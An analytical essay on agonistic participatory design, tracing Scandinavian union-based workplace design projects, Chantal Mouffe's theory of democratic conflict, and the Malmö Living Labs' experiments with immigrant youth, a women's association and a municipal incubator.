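# Agonistic participatory design: the Malmö Living Labs, Chantal Mouffe and public involvement in AI

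## Workplace democracy and Mouffe's theory of democratic conflict

Agonistic participatory design is an approach to building technology together with the people it affects. Unlike in most such approaches, the designers try to give lasting disputes a place where people can argue them openly, and they do not treat agreement as the goal. Erling Björgvinsson, Pelle Ehn and Per-Anders Hillgren, three researchers at Malmö University in Sweden, developed it while running the Malmö Living Labs, a group of small design labs. They first described it in *Participatory design and “democratizing innovation”*, a 2010 conference paper, and then in *Agonistic participatory design* (2012). They drew on a Scandinavian tradition of designing workplace computer systems with trade unions, in which Ehn had taken part, and on the work of Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist who holds that democracy depends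 on conflict.

### Designing with the unions

Participatory design means designing technology together with the people who will use it or be affected by it. Stewart-Halevy's *News from Nowhere* traces the practice to 1970, when computer scientists, social researchers and off-duty workers began to study the effects of automation in four Norwegian and Swedish metal factories. The Norwegian metalworkers' union had started its own research project that year. At first it followed the usual consultancy pattern, in which researchers investigated and local unions commented. Ehn's *Scandinavian Design* reports that the union people could not apply the findings to their daily work, so local unions instead chose the problems and the researchers helped study them. One result was a new kind of contract, the data agreement. A national data agreement of April 1975 required management to tell employees'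 representatives about planned computer systems early and in language non-specialists could follow.

Ehn and his colleagues took what they called a conflict view of the workplace. They believed that workers and managers quarrelled because they wanted different things, not because of misunderstandings that a good analysis would clear up. The researchers deliberately sided with the workers.

The Swedish project DEMOS began in 1975 and ran for four years. One of its four sites was a locomotive repair shop in Örebro. In 1974 the State Railways had told the union there that a computer-based planning system, ISA-KLAR, was coming. Management set up project groups, each with at least one union representative. The groups interviewed the repair workers and broke their jobs into tiny steps. The system would then issue instructions for actions as small as walking to the carriage, crawling into position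 and taking out a cotter pin.

After two years of this, the union started its own investigation, with fourteen participants. It wanted the DEMOS researchers only to check the timings, but as they discussed the problem, the union and the researchers came to think that the timings mattered much less than the prospect that skilled repair workers would end up just following a list. The union also found that its seats in management's groups gave it almost no influence, because the discussions stayed technical and never turned to who would plan the work in future. It demanded a halt to ISA-KLAR until the union and management had agreed on its design and use. The central union backed the demand, and management officially accepted it. New planning groups, in which two repair workers sat with a supervisor and a production technician, proposed that every worker learn the whole cycle from dismantling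 to final installation and that the teams plan their own work.

Björgvinsson and colleagues call the procedures that researchers developed for such local disputes "negotiation models". In Örebro, the union investigated on its own, turned its findings into demands, and negotiated over them. Its demands of May 1978 would have made this sequence permanent by requiring management to open a project's directives to negotiation before the project started, and to count the cost of the union's parallel investigation as part of the investment. Swedish law supported some of this. From January 1977, the Joint Regulation Act required employers to negotiate before making major changes in production, though they could decide alone if the talks failed. The act also gave unions access to the documents that management relied on.

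A later project, UTOPIA, moved from contesting systems to designing them. It began in 1981 as a collaboration with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union on software for laying out newspaper pages. Interviews and system diagrams had little success, but mock-ups worked far better. *Co-operative Design*, a look back at the project, lists wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer and paper menus. With these props, the graphic workers could do page make-up on equipment that did not yet exist, and a typesetter who would never have objected to a flow chart could show where a design got in the way. The commercial outcome was poor, as the vendor ran short of capital and sold the rights.

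### Mouffe's case against consensus

The Malmö authors turned to Mouffe's book *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) for a theory of how such disputes relate to democracy. She argues for it step by step in her working paper *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000).

Mouffe starts from the claim that people hold conflicting values and that reasoning cannot settle some of these conflicts. Her main example is liberal democracy, which promises both individual rights and rule by the people. These two promises conflict, so societies keep renegotiating the balance between them. She draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's point that argument only works between people who already share ways of living and judging. She does not think every dispute is of this kind, as she notes in a later article, Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*. Whether a bridge will bear a lorry, for example,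 has a right answer.

Mouffe argues that every consensus excludes someone, because somebody has to close the discussion, and closing it rules out options that other people wanted. She thinks those who decide should take responsibility for the exclusion instead of claiming that reason required it.

The most important step in Mouffe's argument concerns hegemony, an idea she had developed in the 1980s with the theorist Ernesto Laclau. On this account, power not only constrains people but also shapes who they are and what they take for granted, until one group's way of ordering things seems natural or neutral. Procedures are not neutral either, because a rule about who may speak, and on what, already contains a view of what matters.

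If conflict and power are permanent, a democracy that promises to remove them can only hide them. Mouffe argues that democratic politics should instead turn antagonism into agonism. Antagonism is a struggle between enemies who deny each other's right to take part, while agonism is a struggle between adversaries who oppose each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them.

The permanence of conflict does not show that a democracy should give it more room, since disease is permanent too. Mouffe fills this gap with an empirical claim. She argues that when politics offers no real choice between democratic positions, people lose interest or direct their passions toward ethnic and religious identities that democratic institutions cannot manage. She points to the advance of far-right parties in Europe. Her diagnosis is plausible, but she does not test it against other explanations.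 In *Theorizing democratic conflicts beyond agonism*, August and Westphal complain that agonistic theorists in general stress the importance of conflict while disregarding its dynamics. Judging how much conflict is healthy requires an account of when disputes cool and when they escalate.

Mouffe criticizes the two leading philosophers of deliberation, John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas. Rawls hoped that citizens with irreconcilable religious and moral views could still agree, in public matters, on a shared conception of justice. Habermas relied on procedure, arguing that if everyone affected can speak on equal terms and only the better argument counts, the result deserves everyone's assent. Mouffe shares their dislike of the older view that democracy is just a market in votes and interests, but she rejects their hope that some principles or procedures can be free of conflicts of value. She agrees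 with Habermas's objection that Rawls's notion of the reasonable brings in disputed philosophy, and with Rawls's reply that Habermas's procedure has substantive commitments built into it.

Habermas knew that real discussions fall short of his ideal, and used it as a standard for judging them. Mouffe answers that the ideal is unreachable in principle, because the particular attachments that get in the way of impartial discussion also make any discussion possible. But an unreachable ideal can still serve as a standard. And her complaint that a consensus excludes someone is persuasive mainly to readers who already believe that the group owed the excluded person a hearing, which is close to what Habermas believes.

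An example shows how bargaining, deliberation, agonism and antagonism differ. Suppose a town council proposes cameras for a square where teenagers gather at night. Residents who are afraid to cross the square say the cameras would make them freer, and the teenagers say the opposite. If the two groups bargain, each treats its own wishes as fixed, and they might agree to cameras until midnight in return for a youth club. If they deliberate, they look for a rule that both have reason to accept, and expect to revise their views along the way. If the dispute is agonistic, they campaign against each other over what freedom in the square means, and after the council votes, the losing side keeps arguing in public that the council chose the wrong idea of freedom. They may also make the midnight deal, but only as a truce. The dispute becomes antagonistic when the residents want the teenagers gone for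 good, or the teenagers start to treat the residents as an occupying power. In *Democratic Politics and Conflict*, Mouffe says this shift happens when people who had seemed merely different begin to look like a threat to one's own identity and existence.

For Mouffe, adversaries must share an allegiance to liberty and equality, but she expects them always to disagree about what these require. She calls this a "conflictual consensus". She also accepts that a democracy must treat some forms of confrontation as illegitimate, and asks only that people admit they draw that line for political reasons.

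### Why would adversaries keep the rules?

The weakest point of the theory is its rule that adversaries respect each other. If every order rests on power, so does this rule, and a side strong enough to ignore it seems to have no reason to keep it. The worry is greater because Mouffe builds on Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defined politics by the distinction between friend and enemy and later served the Nazi regime. *Enemies of the right kind* (2025) reports her critics' charge that nobody can reconcile Schmitt's politics with liberal democracy.

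The political theorist Stephen K. White objects that if politics is fundamentally a struggle between friends and enemies, fairness comes second. People will observe democratic norms when doing so is easy and drop them when they get in the way of winning. Mouffe relies on liberal democratic institutions to contain the hostility, but the citizens who staff those institutions may also see the world in terms of friends and enemies. White has in mind the attempts to overturn the 2020 American presidential election. He proposes to build into the theory from the start the moral principle that every person has equal standing to say no to the norms they live under and to demand a justification for them.

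Mouffe could reply from her account of allegiance. People keep democratic rules because they have lived among practices and institutions that made them democratic citizens, not because a philosopher has shown them that the rules are rational. The way to get more such citizens is to multiply those practices. She could add that White is no better placed, since his principle also restrains only those who already hold it. And "all order rests on power" does not mean that all orders are alike. Some forms of power are more compatible with democratic values than others, and she says the job is to build those.

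This reply meets about half of the objection. It explains how people come to respect common rules, and it is fair to say that no theory could motivate them by itself. But it gives someone tempted to cheat no reason to hold back, and it leaves a bystander with little to say against the cheat beyond "we don't do that here". To say more, Mouffe would have to treat some minimum of equality as settled, but in her theory the meaning of equality is among the things adversaries fight over. The reply also makes agonism depend on slow work done beforehand, because calling opponents adversaries will not help where the habits are missing. *Enemies of the right kind* finds an example of this work in Saul Alinsky's community organising, and offers a qualified defence of Mouffe on that basis. Collective bargaining in Scandinavia might be another example.

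### How agonistic was workplace design?

Björgvinsson and colleagues say that the early union projects were already agonistic. They write that hegemony within companies was at stake and that the negotiation models were attempts to turn antagonistic struggles into agonistic ones, so one might call their own approach "just a continuation" of the older work.

Much of what happened in Örebro fits Mouffe's theory. Management's groups treated the planning of work as a technical matter, a clear example of hegemony, and the union's investigation made it a dispute about control again. The union did not try to remove management, and one of its demands was that management itself carry out the long-term planning. A 1988 report cited by Ehn credits the agreement on computer systems with creating the conditions for a dialogue. It also mentions a new managing director whose ideas about efficient organisation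 largely overlapped with the union's, and it is hard to tell how much of the later goodwill was due to him.

Ehn and Mouffe both rely on Wittgenstein's remark that people who communicate must agree in judgements as well as in definitions. Ehn used it to explain why designers and graphic workers understood each other once they handled mock-ups together, whereas Mouffe uses it to identify the limits of agreement.

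The claim of continuity is less convincing about the conditions under which these people argued. The workplace conflicts had two organised sides, and everyone knew who could sign an agreement. From 1977, partway through the Örebro investigation, a statute obliged the employer to negotiate. The designers had created none of these conditions. The same statute limited what a union could win. A union could delay a decision, and where the parties had signed a codetermination agreement, its interpretation of a disputed point prevailed until they settled the matter. It could not take over the firm as an opposition party takes over a government. Mouffe's adversaries compete for hegemony, whereas the Swedish unions negotiated under someone else's. Much of what they did was the kind of bargaining that ends in a midnight deal.

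Ehn also mentions differences of interest among workers themselves, between skilled and unskilled workers, men and women, and different unions. In the newspaper industry, he feared that a lack of cooperation among the unions, more than the owners or the vendors, might defeat what UTOPIA stood for. His answer was solidarity among the groups of workers. An agonistic theorist ought to be uneasy about that, because it amounts to asking workers for consensus among themselves to help them in their conflict with others.

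The early projects were agonistic in how they treated conflict and in refusing to accept technical decisions as neutral, but they could rely on the established parties and rules of Swedish labour relations. Björgvinsson and colleagues acknowledge that the challenges change when designers move into public space. A dispute there may have a dozen sides, some with no organisation, and no equivalent of the Joint Regulation Act obliges anyone to negotiate.

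## How the Malmö designers made room for disagreement

When the Malmö researchers moved from workplaces into the city, they found that management scholars already had a theory of how design could be democratic. Its best-known advocate was Eric von Hippel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the 2010 paper takes the phrase in its title from his book. Von Hippel argued in *Democratizing Innovation* (2005) that innovation is becoming democratic because the people and firms that use products can increasingly develop them for themselves. His opening example is a group of windsurfers in Hawaii who were competing to jump higher in 1978 but kept coming off their boards in mid-air and hurting themselves. One of them, Larry Stanley, remembered a small experimental board with footstraps and tried jumping with it. Within a day or two several of his friends had straps on their boards, and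 manufacturers later adopted the idea. Von Hippel calls people like Stanley lead users. They run into a need before most of the market does and stand to gain a lot from meeting it.

Björgvinsson and colleagues thought von Hippel had a poor idea of democracy. In their view, he reduced innovation to making products, and democracy to having the tools and information to make more of them. Since only a small elite of lead users benefits, they called the result a "competitive elite market democracy", which they said was an oxymoron. They preferred a test from the social scientist Andrew Barry, who judges an innovation by how far it opens up new questions and possibilities. They also asked whether it improved people's living conditions or democratic life. By these standards, an innovation could be a law, a service or a new relationship between two groups instead of a product.

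The definition mattered to them in practice because one funder expected the labs to produce new media products with private companies, and another expected jobs and start-ups.

The criticism is partly unfair. Von Hippel writes about services as well as products, and his lead users are not obviously an elite. He cites studies in which between 10 and nearly 40 percent of users had developed or modified a product, though about half of those studies were not designed to measure how common this is. He thinks reserving good design tools for a few senior designers is wasteful, because nobody can tell in advance who will have the useful idea. Much of his book is about users who give their designs away, and he warns that large firms can use patent thickets against small innovators.

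Von Hippel defines a user as a firm or person that expects to benefit from using a product, so his theory leaves out people whom a product harms. By this definition, the State Railways was the user of the planning system in the Örebro repair shop. If the railway had written the software itself, that would have been user innovation, but the repair workers would have had no more say than before. Von Hippel concludes that user innovation very probably raises social welfare, but this doesn't settle who should decide what to make. Ehn, Nilsson and Topgaard (2014) put the criticism better in *Making Futures*, a collection of essays about the Malmö work. They agree with von Hippel that users create much of the value, but they want people to argue about what counts as value, and for whom.

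### Things, infrastructuring and publics

The 2010 paper combines three ideas to describe a kind of design that would allow this argument. It takes one of them, the Thing, from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. In old Nordic and Germanic societies, a thing was an assembly where people handled disputes and made political decisions. The word only later came to mean an object. Latour wanted to recover the older sense, so a Thing, with a capital letter, is a gathering of people and objects around a disputed issue. The objects matter because people often do not know what they disagree about until they have something in front of them. A finished product can also become a Thing, once people find that it affects them in ways nobody planned.

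Infrastructuring is the slower work that makes such gatherings possible. Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder, who studied large information systems, argued that somebody has to keep fitting infrastructure to the different settings in which people use it, and that it is not a base layer on which other activities simply run. The prologue to Ehn and colleagues' collection describes a wireless network in Orkney, off the north coast of Scotland, whose designer had not considered the tide. Each time the sea rose, it broke the signal. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman similarly described design as a way of entering existing working relations, with their alliances and quarrels. The Malmö researchers concluded from these ideas that a project with fixed aims and an end date was too narrow. They wanted to build relations and trust over years, so that people could assemble quickly when an issue arose.

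The designers hoped these gatherings would become agonistic public spaces, where groups with opposed concerns can dispute an issue openly without having to reach consensus. They drew on Mouffe for this idea. They needed her work because infrastructuring, as Björgvinsson notes in his chapter of the collection, offers little guidance on how to distribute power.

Infrastructuring means aligning people's interests well enough for them to work together, while an agonistic space requires some of those interests to stay opposed. Björgvinsson calls this a balancing act. It is hard because the same designer has to do both. A designer who has spent a year winning a company's trust would also have to start an argument with it.

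In their 2012 article, Björgvinsson and colleagues also consider who belongs in the assembly. They take their answer from the American philosopher John Dewey, who held in the 1920s that a public forms around an issue that affects its members. A city therefore has many publics, which come and go. Per Linde, another Malmö researcher, connects this idea with Dewey's debate with the journalist Walter Lippmann. Both men thought that a public forms around problems too complicated for experts, institutions or an existing community to settle.

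Dewey's idea suits a city, where nobody can list the parties to a dispute about buses until it starts. But the idea only helps to identify the people with a stake, and does not oblige anyone to answer them.

### How the labs worked

Malmö, a sharply segregated city of about 300,000 people, had lost its major industries and was remaking itself as a university and media city. The first lab, the Stage, opened in 2007 around an arts centre called Inkonst. Two more followed from late 2009: the Neighbourhood, in the suburbs of Rosengård and Fosie, and the Factory, a workshop for building prototypes. The researchers kept the labs small because they thought trust depended on close working relations. By the time of the 2010 paper, they had run some 30 experiments with 300 participants and 18 organisations and companies. By the 2012 article, the totals were about 50 experiments, 500 participants and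 more than 25 organisations. These figures do not show how often people argued.

The researchers began with a group at the margins of Swedish society and asked what it was already doing and what concerned it. They did not decide beforehand which technology to use or who else should take part. Then they looked for partners, often getting to know each one separately before bringing them together, which they call match-making. Anders Emilson, in Ehn and colleagues' collection, treats match-making as a form of prototyping, in which the designers try another combination of people if the first fails.

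Next, the partners tried out something small in a real setting, usually at short notice and without a complicated contract. Speed and simplicity mattered to the marginal groups, some of which had joined established institutions' funding applications and found them slow and incomprehensible. The researchers expected differences to come out during the experiment and did not try to settle them all first. This makes sense because a trial raises questions that people can avoid in a discussion. Once there is a plan to play music on a particular bus, someone has to decide whose logo goes on the press release and who may apply for a patent.

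The 2012 article reuses much of the earlier text but cuts von Hippel to a few passing mentions. It adds Dewey and a third case, a planned incubator for social enterprises. The authors are more critical of their own results, and they use the word "agonistic" much more freely, sometimes without good reason.

### RGRA and the city buses

RGRA was a hip-hop youth organisation whose name means "the voice and face of the street". Its members, most of them between 12 and 20, were first- and second-generation immigrants from Malmö's suburbs. They made music and videos, felt that the Swedish media showed their neighbourhoods only in a bad light, and wanted to be more visible in the city.

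One early experiment was Barcode Beats, an instrument that design students built with RGRA. It turned the barcodes on groceries into hip-hop loops, and the teenagers performed with it in Malmö's biggest grocery store, with the owner's consent. Many Arab immigrants in the city felt that staff watched them whenever they shopped, which gave the performance its point. In 2010 Björgvinsson and colleagues called it a playful performance, but in 2012 they described it as an agonistic challenge to the hegemony of the dominant Swedish culture. The later description seems too strong. The performance may have changed how the teenagers felt in a shop, but a dispute between adversaries needs two sides, and neither paper mentions anyone who objected.

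The bus experiment began at an early workshop, where RGRA's members imagined having their own radio tower. Many of them spent up to two hours a day on buses to and from school, so the group thought of fitting buses with Bluetooth senders from which passengers could download RGRA's songs to their phones. The researchers brought in Do-Fi, a company that made Bluetooth services. Skånetrafiken, which was in charge of the region's public transport, and Veolia, which ran many of the city's bus routes, agreed to give access to the buses.

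Each partner wanted something different. RGRA wanted an audience, and Do-Fi wanted a new product. The researchers saw a chance to study media designed for particular places, and the network later won a grant to develop a cheap portable sender. The bus company was interested in a new service for commuters and suggested quizzes. It also hoped the system would distract teenagers from wrecking the seats, so it saw RGRA's listeners partly as vandals. One device could serve all these purposes, and the trial went ahead. Linde and Book report in the 2014 collection that the musicians, the passengers and the bus company all enjoyed it.

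The partners also quarrelled over Veolia, whose international branch was building transport infrastructure in East Jerusalem, which many Arabs regard as occupied Palestinian territory. RGRA's members were divided over whether to work with the company, though they could gain money and contacts by staying. They stayed on condition that their logo and Veolia's never appeared next to each other in press material. They told themselves that they were working with the researchers and Do-Fi, and with Veolia only indirectly.

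This compromise was sensible, but it was closer to the midnight deal over the cameras in the town square than to agonism, because it let RGRA's members keep their objection without making Veolia respond. The main argument seems to have taken place inside RGRA.

A second quarrel, over who owned the media space on a bus, fits Mouffe's theory better. The bus company insisted that it owned all the advertising space, including the wireless channels. RGRA answered that anyone riding the bus could send music to the other passengers. The two sides openly disagreed about what kind of place a bus is, but neither had a forum in which to pursue the argument. Linde and Book write that despite early hopes of cooperation, the project turned to what RGRA could do with the sender elsewhere. The group used it, for example, at an event called the Parliament of the Suburbs, where young people debated with politicians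 and the police. This was useful, but it did not change the company's claim to the media space on the buses.

### A game about ordinary places

RGRA also worked with a games company, Ozma, on a mobile game called Urblove. Players received part of a story and a riddle by text message, and had to go to a particular spot to find the answer before the next part arrived. RGRA's members wrote routes through their own neighbourhoods for outsiders to play. One of the first was a murder mystery that passed a place where someone had died a few years before, which was awkward because the project was meant to give people a fresh view of the area.

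In Hermodsdal, a housing area of about 3,000 people with a reputation for crime, two groups of young men working separately picked nearly the same places: a yard, a small grocery, a bus stop, an underpass and a flagpole. Linde and Book had expected them either to choose attractive spots to improve the area's image or to play up its reputation to frighten visitors. A teacher at one of the schools in the project complained that the places were boring. Linde and Book came to think that both they and the teacher were judging by an outsider's idea of what is interesting. The bus stop was where people met and exchanged news, and the underpass both joined and divided two neighbourhoods.

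This is perhaps the RGRA experiment that best supports leaving the outcome open. If the designers had chosen the route, they would have built their own idea of the neighbourhood into it and probably never noticed. By 2012 RGRA was also sharing profits with Ozma from game routes they sold to the City of Malmö, though Björgvinsson and colleagues were unsure whether RGRA would ever gain as much as the companies and the university.

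### Was the match-making too polite?

In 2010 Björgvinsson and colleagues raised the main objection to their own method when they wondered whether the match-making was "too consensus driven" and took too little account of existing hegemony. They asked whether they should have joined RGRA in confronting the bus company about the Middle East. In 2012 they asked the same about the digital space on the buses. Public transport had once belonged to the state, but private operators now ran much of it and passed the advertising space on to media companies, which left citizens with less access to that space. They also admitted that their Things had been too short-lived and that they could have done more to keep the public debate going.

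The researchers were right to worry, because they had found their partners through match-making, which attracts a company by showing it what it might gain. A company that joined for a new commuter service can leave when the conversation turns to Jerusalem, and this one controlled the buses. The researchers were also under pressure from a funder that wanted close collaboration with business.

The researchers have a good defence in the case of East Jerusalem, because RGRA's members had weighed the matter and decided to carry on. If the researchers had pushed for a confrontation, they would have risked the group's access and income for a fight it had chosen not to have. The defence is weaker for the ownership of the media space, where RGRA had taken a clear position against the company. The researchers could have helped it put the question to Skånetrafiken or to the passengers.

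### Adversarial design

Designers can make a dispute last longer than an experiment by building it into an object. The 2012 article acknowledges that the Malmö labs were less good at this than the designers Carl DiSalvo, an American design researcher, has written about. DiSalvo (2012), in *Adversarial Design*, also starts from Mouffe, but while she uses "adversary" for a relation between people, he calls an object adversarial if its design provokes or expresses disagreement. One of his examples is a pack of toy robot dogs that the artist Natalie Jeremijenko fitted with pollution sensors. In 2002, she and others released the dogs on the site of a former glass factory in the Bronx to look for toxic residue, and the release also drew media attention.

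DiSalvo distinguishes design for politics, which helps existing government work better, from political design, which challenges existing arrangements and opens them to dispute. His example of design for politics is a programme by the American Institute of Graphic Arts to redesign ballots and polling-place signs, whose guidelines a federal election commission accepted in 2007. His example of political design is Million Dollar Blocks, a set of maps by Laura Kurgan and her colleagues at Columbia University. Crime maps normally show where crimes happen, but Kurgan mapped where prisoners had lived. She found single city blocks whose residents cost the government more than a million dollars a year to imprison. Anyone who sees the map is likely to wonder how else that money could have been spent to help the block.

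The contrast is useful, but it describes designers' aims better than the effects of their work. Mouffe holds that procedures are never neutral, so a ballot is political too, and a clearer one could change who wins. DiSalvo does not deny that work such as improving ballots matters, but he says it is not inherently political in the agonistic sense.

Kurgan's maps have an advantage over the bus experiment because they do not depend on the cooperation of the people being criticized. A prison department cannot end the argument by withdrawing from the project, and the maps remain after the designers leave. But Kurgan chose the question, although she and her colleagues did hold a workshop with community organisations. In the Malmö method, the people concerned help decide what the issue is from the start.

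It is also hard to tell from an object alone which kind of design it belongs to. A Bluetooth sender looks the same whether it offers passengers the bus company's quizzes or RGRA's songs. It would have raised no political question as a commuter service, but it became political when RGRA claimed a right to use it and the company refused.

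## Unequal power and the limits of bringing everyone together

RGRA risked little by quarrelling with the bus company, but the stakes were higher in two later Malmö cases. In one, a group of immigrant women was seeking recognition in the city while someone repeatedly set fire to their meeting place. In the other, the researchers tried to give marginal groups a say in how the municipality would support new enterprises.

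### The Herrgård women

Herrgårds Women Association met in Rosengård and had about 400 members, half of them children. Five women had founded it because they felt excluded from Swedish society. Most members were Afghan, and others came from Iran, Iraq and Bosnia. Many could not read and spoke little Swedish. They cooked, sewed, made carpets and held study circles on sexual health. Because families trusted them, they could also step in when a quarrel over honour threatened to turn violent. When the researchers asked officials who was doing good work in the area, the officials kept naming the same two organisations, both of which the municipality already supported. The researchers met the women through RGRA instead.

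Emilson, Hillgren and their colleague Anna Seravalli describe the collaboration in Ehn and colleagues' collection. The collaboration began with tea and conversation because many of the women's meetings with the municipality had broken down, partly over language and partly because civil servants set the agenda and were short of time. The women wanted Swedish society to value their skills, but said the authorities regarded their activities as leisure. The researchers therefore helped them try out two services.

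The first was catering. The staff of an architects' firm tasted the women's food and soon asked for more by its Afghan name. The firm then wanted a written offer with a menu and quantities, which the women were not used to producing, and it turned them down as too expensive. By then the researchers had stepped back because they worried about making the women dependent on them. They later thought they should have helped with the offer.

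The second service was for refugees, mostly aged 13 to 17, who had come to Sweden without their families. The women gave them an Afghan meal and later a cooking class. Most of the teenagers had not eaten home-made Afghan food since leaving their families, in some cases years before. Some municipal representatives told the researchers that the women related to the children in a way a Swedish civil servant would not. The Migration Board later asked about a similar service for single immigrant women, but that service never started.

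To strengthen the association's business skills, the researchers put it in touch with a network of businesswomen. A start-up ran the collaboration and declined the researchers' help, because it wanted to prove it could match people by itself. It put women from both organisations into small project groups, and a business coach asked them early on who their clients were and what their "value proposition" was. The association's members had joined several groups at once. When the coach told each of them to choose one, they feared their association would break up. The businesswomen complained that the association's members came late and missed meetings.

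Both organisations fought for women's rights, but as Björgvinsson and colleagues explain, the businesswomen started from the individual and the association from the group. The association's members said they would only dare to approach Swedish society together. This fits Mouffe's idea of a conflictual consensus better than anything that happened on the buses, since the two sides shared a value and disagreed about what it required. Yet they never argued about it openly. The start-up had settled the matter in advance by choosing a format in which each woman picked her own project. When the researchers suggested a slower pace, the founders refused, saying that the collective was holding the women back, and the project ended.

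The researchers also wondered whether the trade unions, with which participatory design had begun, would accuse the women of undercutting regular jobs, because their non-profit association paid lower taxes and social fees than a company would. A successful business could also cause conflict at home by giving the women a standing that their husbands lacked. Many of the husbands were unemployed and had lost their authority on arriving in Sweden. The women usually kept quiet about what they did.

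Somebody firebombed the association's premises twice in one summer. A few days after the coach told the women to choose, somebody broke in, stole a binder with the members' names and addresses, and started a third fire. The women then asked to pause the project.

Björgvinsson and colleagues count the earlier attacks among the consequences of challenging authority and call the police and public authorities "alarmingly passive". They do not say who the attackers were, so readers cannot tell whether the women's work with the labs was connected to the fires.

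Agonism offers little help against an anonymous arsonist, who is an enemy rather than an adversary. The institutions that Mouffe counts on to contain such hostility did very little. The researchers wrote that an agonistic platform has to sustain disputes "while protecting the people involved", and asked whether they should have brought the violence to public attention, but they did not work out how to do either.

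Some obligations seem clear enough. The people who would bear the risk should decide how visible to become, and designers should ask them beforehand who might object and how. Designers can help keep membership records safe and use their university's standing to press the police. They should make sure that a group can pause a project without losing it, which the start-up would not allow because it had a possible source of funding in view. But designers can be too cautious. The women wanted recognition, and if the researchers had dropped them to protect them, the attackers would presumably have got what they wanted.

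### Three workshops and a thousand jobs

A civil servant responsible for the city's programmes in five low-income areas suggested an incubator for social innovation, an organisation that would help new ventures get started. The municipality commissioned the researchers to run three workshops on how the incubator should work.

The researchers built the workshops around six prospective users: the women's association; a joint venture between RGRA and Do-Fi; Feed'us, a group of young men who wanted to open a recycling and repair workshop; Aluma, a magazine sold by homeless people; a Somali association that hoped to bring immigrant children and Swedish pensioners together through urban farming; and a youth centre that also housed small pets. Civil servants, investors and business developers attended to support these users. Most accepted this secondary role, but a few of the most powerful opted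 out and pursued their plans in less public places.

The municipality wanted a central office with a few business developers. Many participants preferred a distributed incubator that would use existing organisations in the districts. They also wanted to co-own it, and asked who would judge the proposals. The civil servants taking the matter further doubted that the city council would accept this. They came up with a compromise: a conventional incubator in the centre, and local pre-incubators that would include most of the participants' ideas.

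In 2012 Björgvinsson and colleagues judged the results mixed. They wrote that hegemony had not changed, in that the actors who had walked out would get their "business as usual" incubator. But the city had begun work on pre-incubators in its most contentious districts, and Feed'us had obtained funding and the support of an experienced social entrepreneur it had met at a workshop. The researchers thought this case was the only one of the three they described in which they had created a lasting agonistic space.

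Two years later, the result looked worse. Emilson and Hillgren report that the proposal passed to a small network around the city's Trade and Industry Agency. Most of the network's members had a business perspective, and only three people from the workshops were involved. When politicians rejected a draft because they did not understand social innovation, the network took out the references to it. A civil servant got "social innovation" back into the heading, but most of the text now described an incubator for "new jobs and innovation". The outcome was Growth Malmö, which helps existing companies that want to hire. None of the grassroots groups fitted into it. A team of civil servants and one of the researchers wrote a report on the local part of the plan, but nothing happened afterwards. In August 2013, Growth Malmö reported that it had contributed to 1,000 new jobs.

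Emilson and Hillgren call the people who took over "powerful strangers", because they controlled the money and access but never met the groups the incubator was for. The political scientist Tove Dannestam had found that informal networks in Malmö often made decisions before the issues reached a public forum. Emilson and Hillgren conclude that the city needs more inclusive forums, where marginal and powerful groups confront each other.

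This conclusion does not explain why the powerful would come to the workshops. Some ignored their invitations because they had a better place to get what they wanted. The workshops also put them in a supporting role, which may have given them another reason to stay away. But putting them in charge would have turned the workshops into an ordinary consultation. A rule that bound the city would probably have helped more than a better workshop. For example, the council could have promised to answer the participants' proposals in writing, or reserved seats for participants in the group that drafted the decision.

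The powerful strangers may also have had the better plan. Emilson and Hillgren do not dismiss the 1,000 jobs, if that figure is right, and the distributed incubator was never built, so nobody knows what it would have achieved.

### Should weaker groups meet on their own first?

By 2017 Björgvinsson had reached a harsher conclusion. He thought that he and his colleagues had been wrong to believe that designers could combine consensus and dissensus by bringing vastly unequal partners together. He used "dissensus" in the French philosopher Jacques Rancière's sense, to mean a challenge to what people accept as sensible. Partners have to agree on something before they can act together, and the larger ones have more influence over what that is. The smaller ones adjust, and their participation helps make the result look legitimate. He recommended that weaker groups first set up a space of their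 own. They could bring in stronger partners who shared their values, or recruit others later, after making most of the decisions.

His main example is the film *Nasty Old People*. Tangram Film, a small independent company, had made it without money from the Swedish Film Institute and had trouble finding a distributor. In 2009 Björgvinsson's lab and its students worked out alternatives with the company and contacted The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing service, which agreed to distribute and promote the film. It became the first Swedish feature film released free under a Creative Commons licence, which lets people share a work. Within five days, people had downloaded it 14,000 times and volunteers had translated it into thirteen languages. Small cinemas across Europe showed it, and Swedish public television broadcast it a year later. Donations paid off the director's 10,000-euro bank loan.

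The film came out before the 2010 paper on match-making. Björgvinsson says his lab had changed its method by then, after large IT and media companies had taken control of earlier collaborations. So the Malmö researchers were trying both approaches while their best-known papers recommended one of them.

The film succeeded under favourable conditions. A digital copy costs almost nothing, and The Pirate Bay could reach a huge audience without anyone's permission. The women's association needed premises and police protection, which it could not get by withdrawing from the people who controlled them. A defender of the Malmö method could also object that a few like-minded people making decisions in private closely resembles the network behind Growth Malmö. But closed meetings are much easier to justify for people who cannot impose the result on others, and Tangram was deciding what to do with its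 own film, not what the city would do for everyone else, as the network was.

Björgvinsson's later project on company taxes makes a stronger case for having groups work separately. With artists and a financial controller, he examined data on 2,000 companies in Malmö and found that 30 percent of them paid no corporation tax, year after year. The group presented the findings in short animated films. It kept companies and public institutions out because their representatives would probably have vetoed anything so critical.

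He also doubted how much these partnerships were helping the suburbs. The newspaper Sydsvenskan counted 345 research and development projects in Rosengård between 2000 and 2011, costing 319 million kronor in total, with no improvement in school results or employment. In 2014 the writer Nabila Abdul Fattah told researchers to stop making people there into laboratory rats. The figures cover every kind of project, and school results and employment might have been worse without the projects. But the average project cost less than a million kronor, which suggests that Rosengård had plenty of the short projects that infrastructuring was supposed to replace.

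Björgvinsson's advice is in some ways a return to the approach of the 1970s, when the Örebro union also worked out its demands on its own. But unlike the Malmö groups, the union had an employer that could not refuse to meet it.

Hillgren took a different route in 2016, a year before Björgvinsson published his criticism. In *Counter-hegemonic practices; dynamic interplay between agonism, commoning and strategic design*, he, Seravalli and Mette Agger Eriksen looked back on seven years of work. They recommend that designers alternate between phases of supporting either open dispute or commoning, in which people run a shared resource together, and phases of building alliances with the powerful. They admit that these activities conflict with each other.

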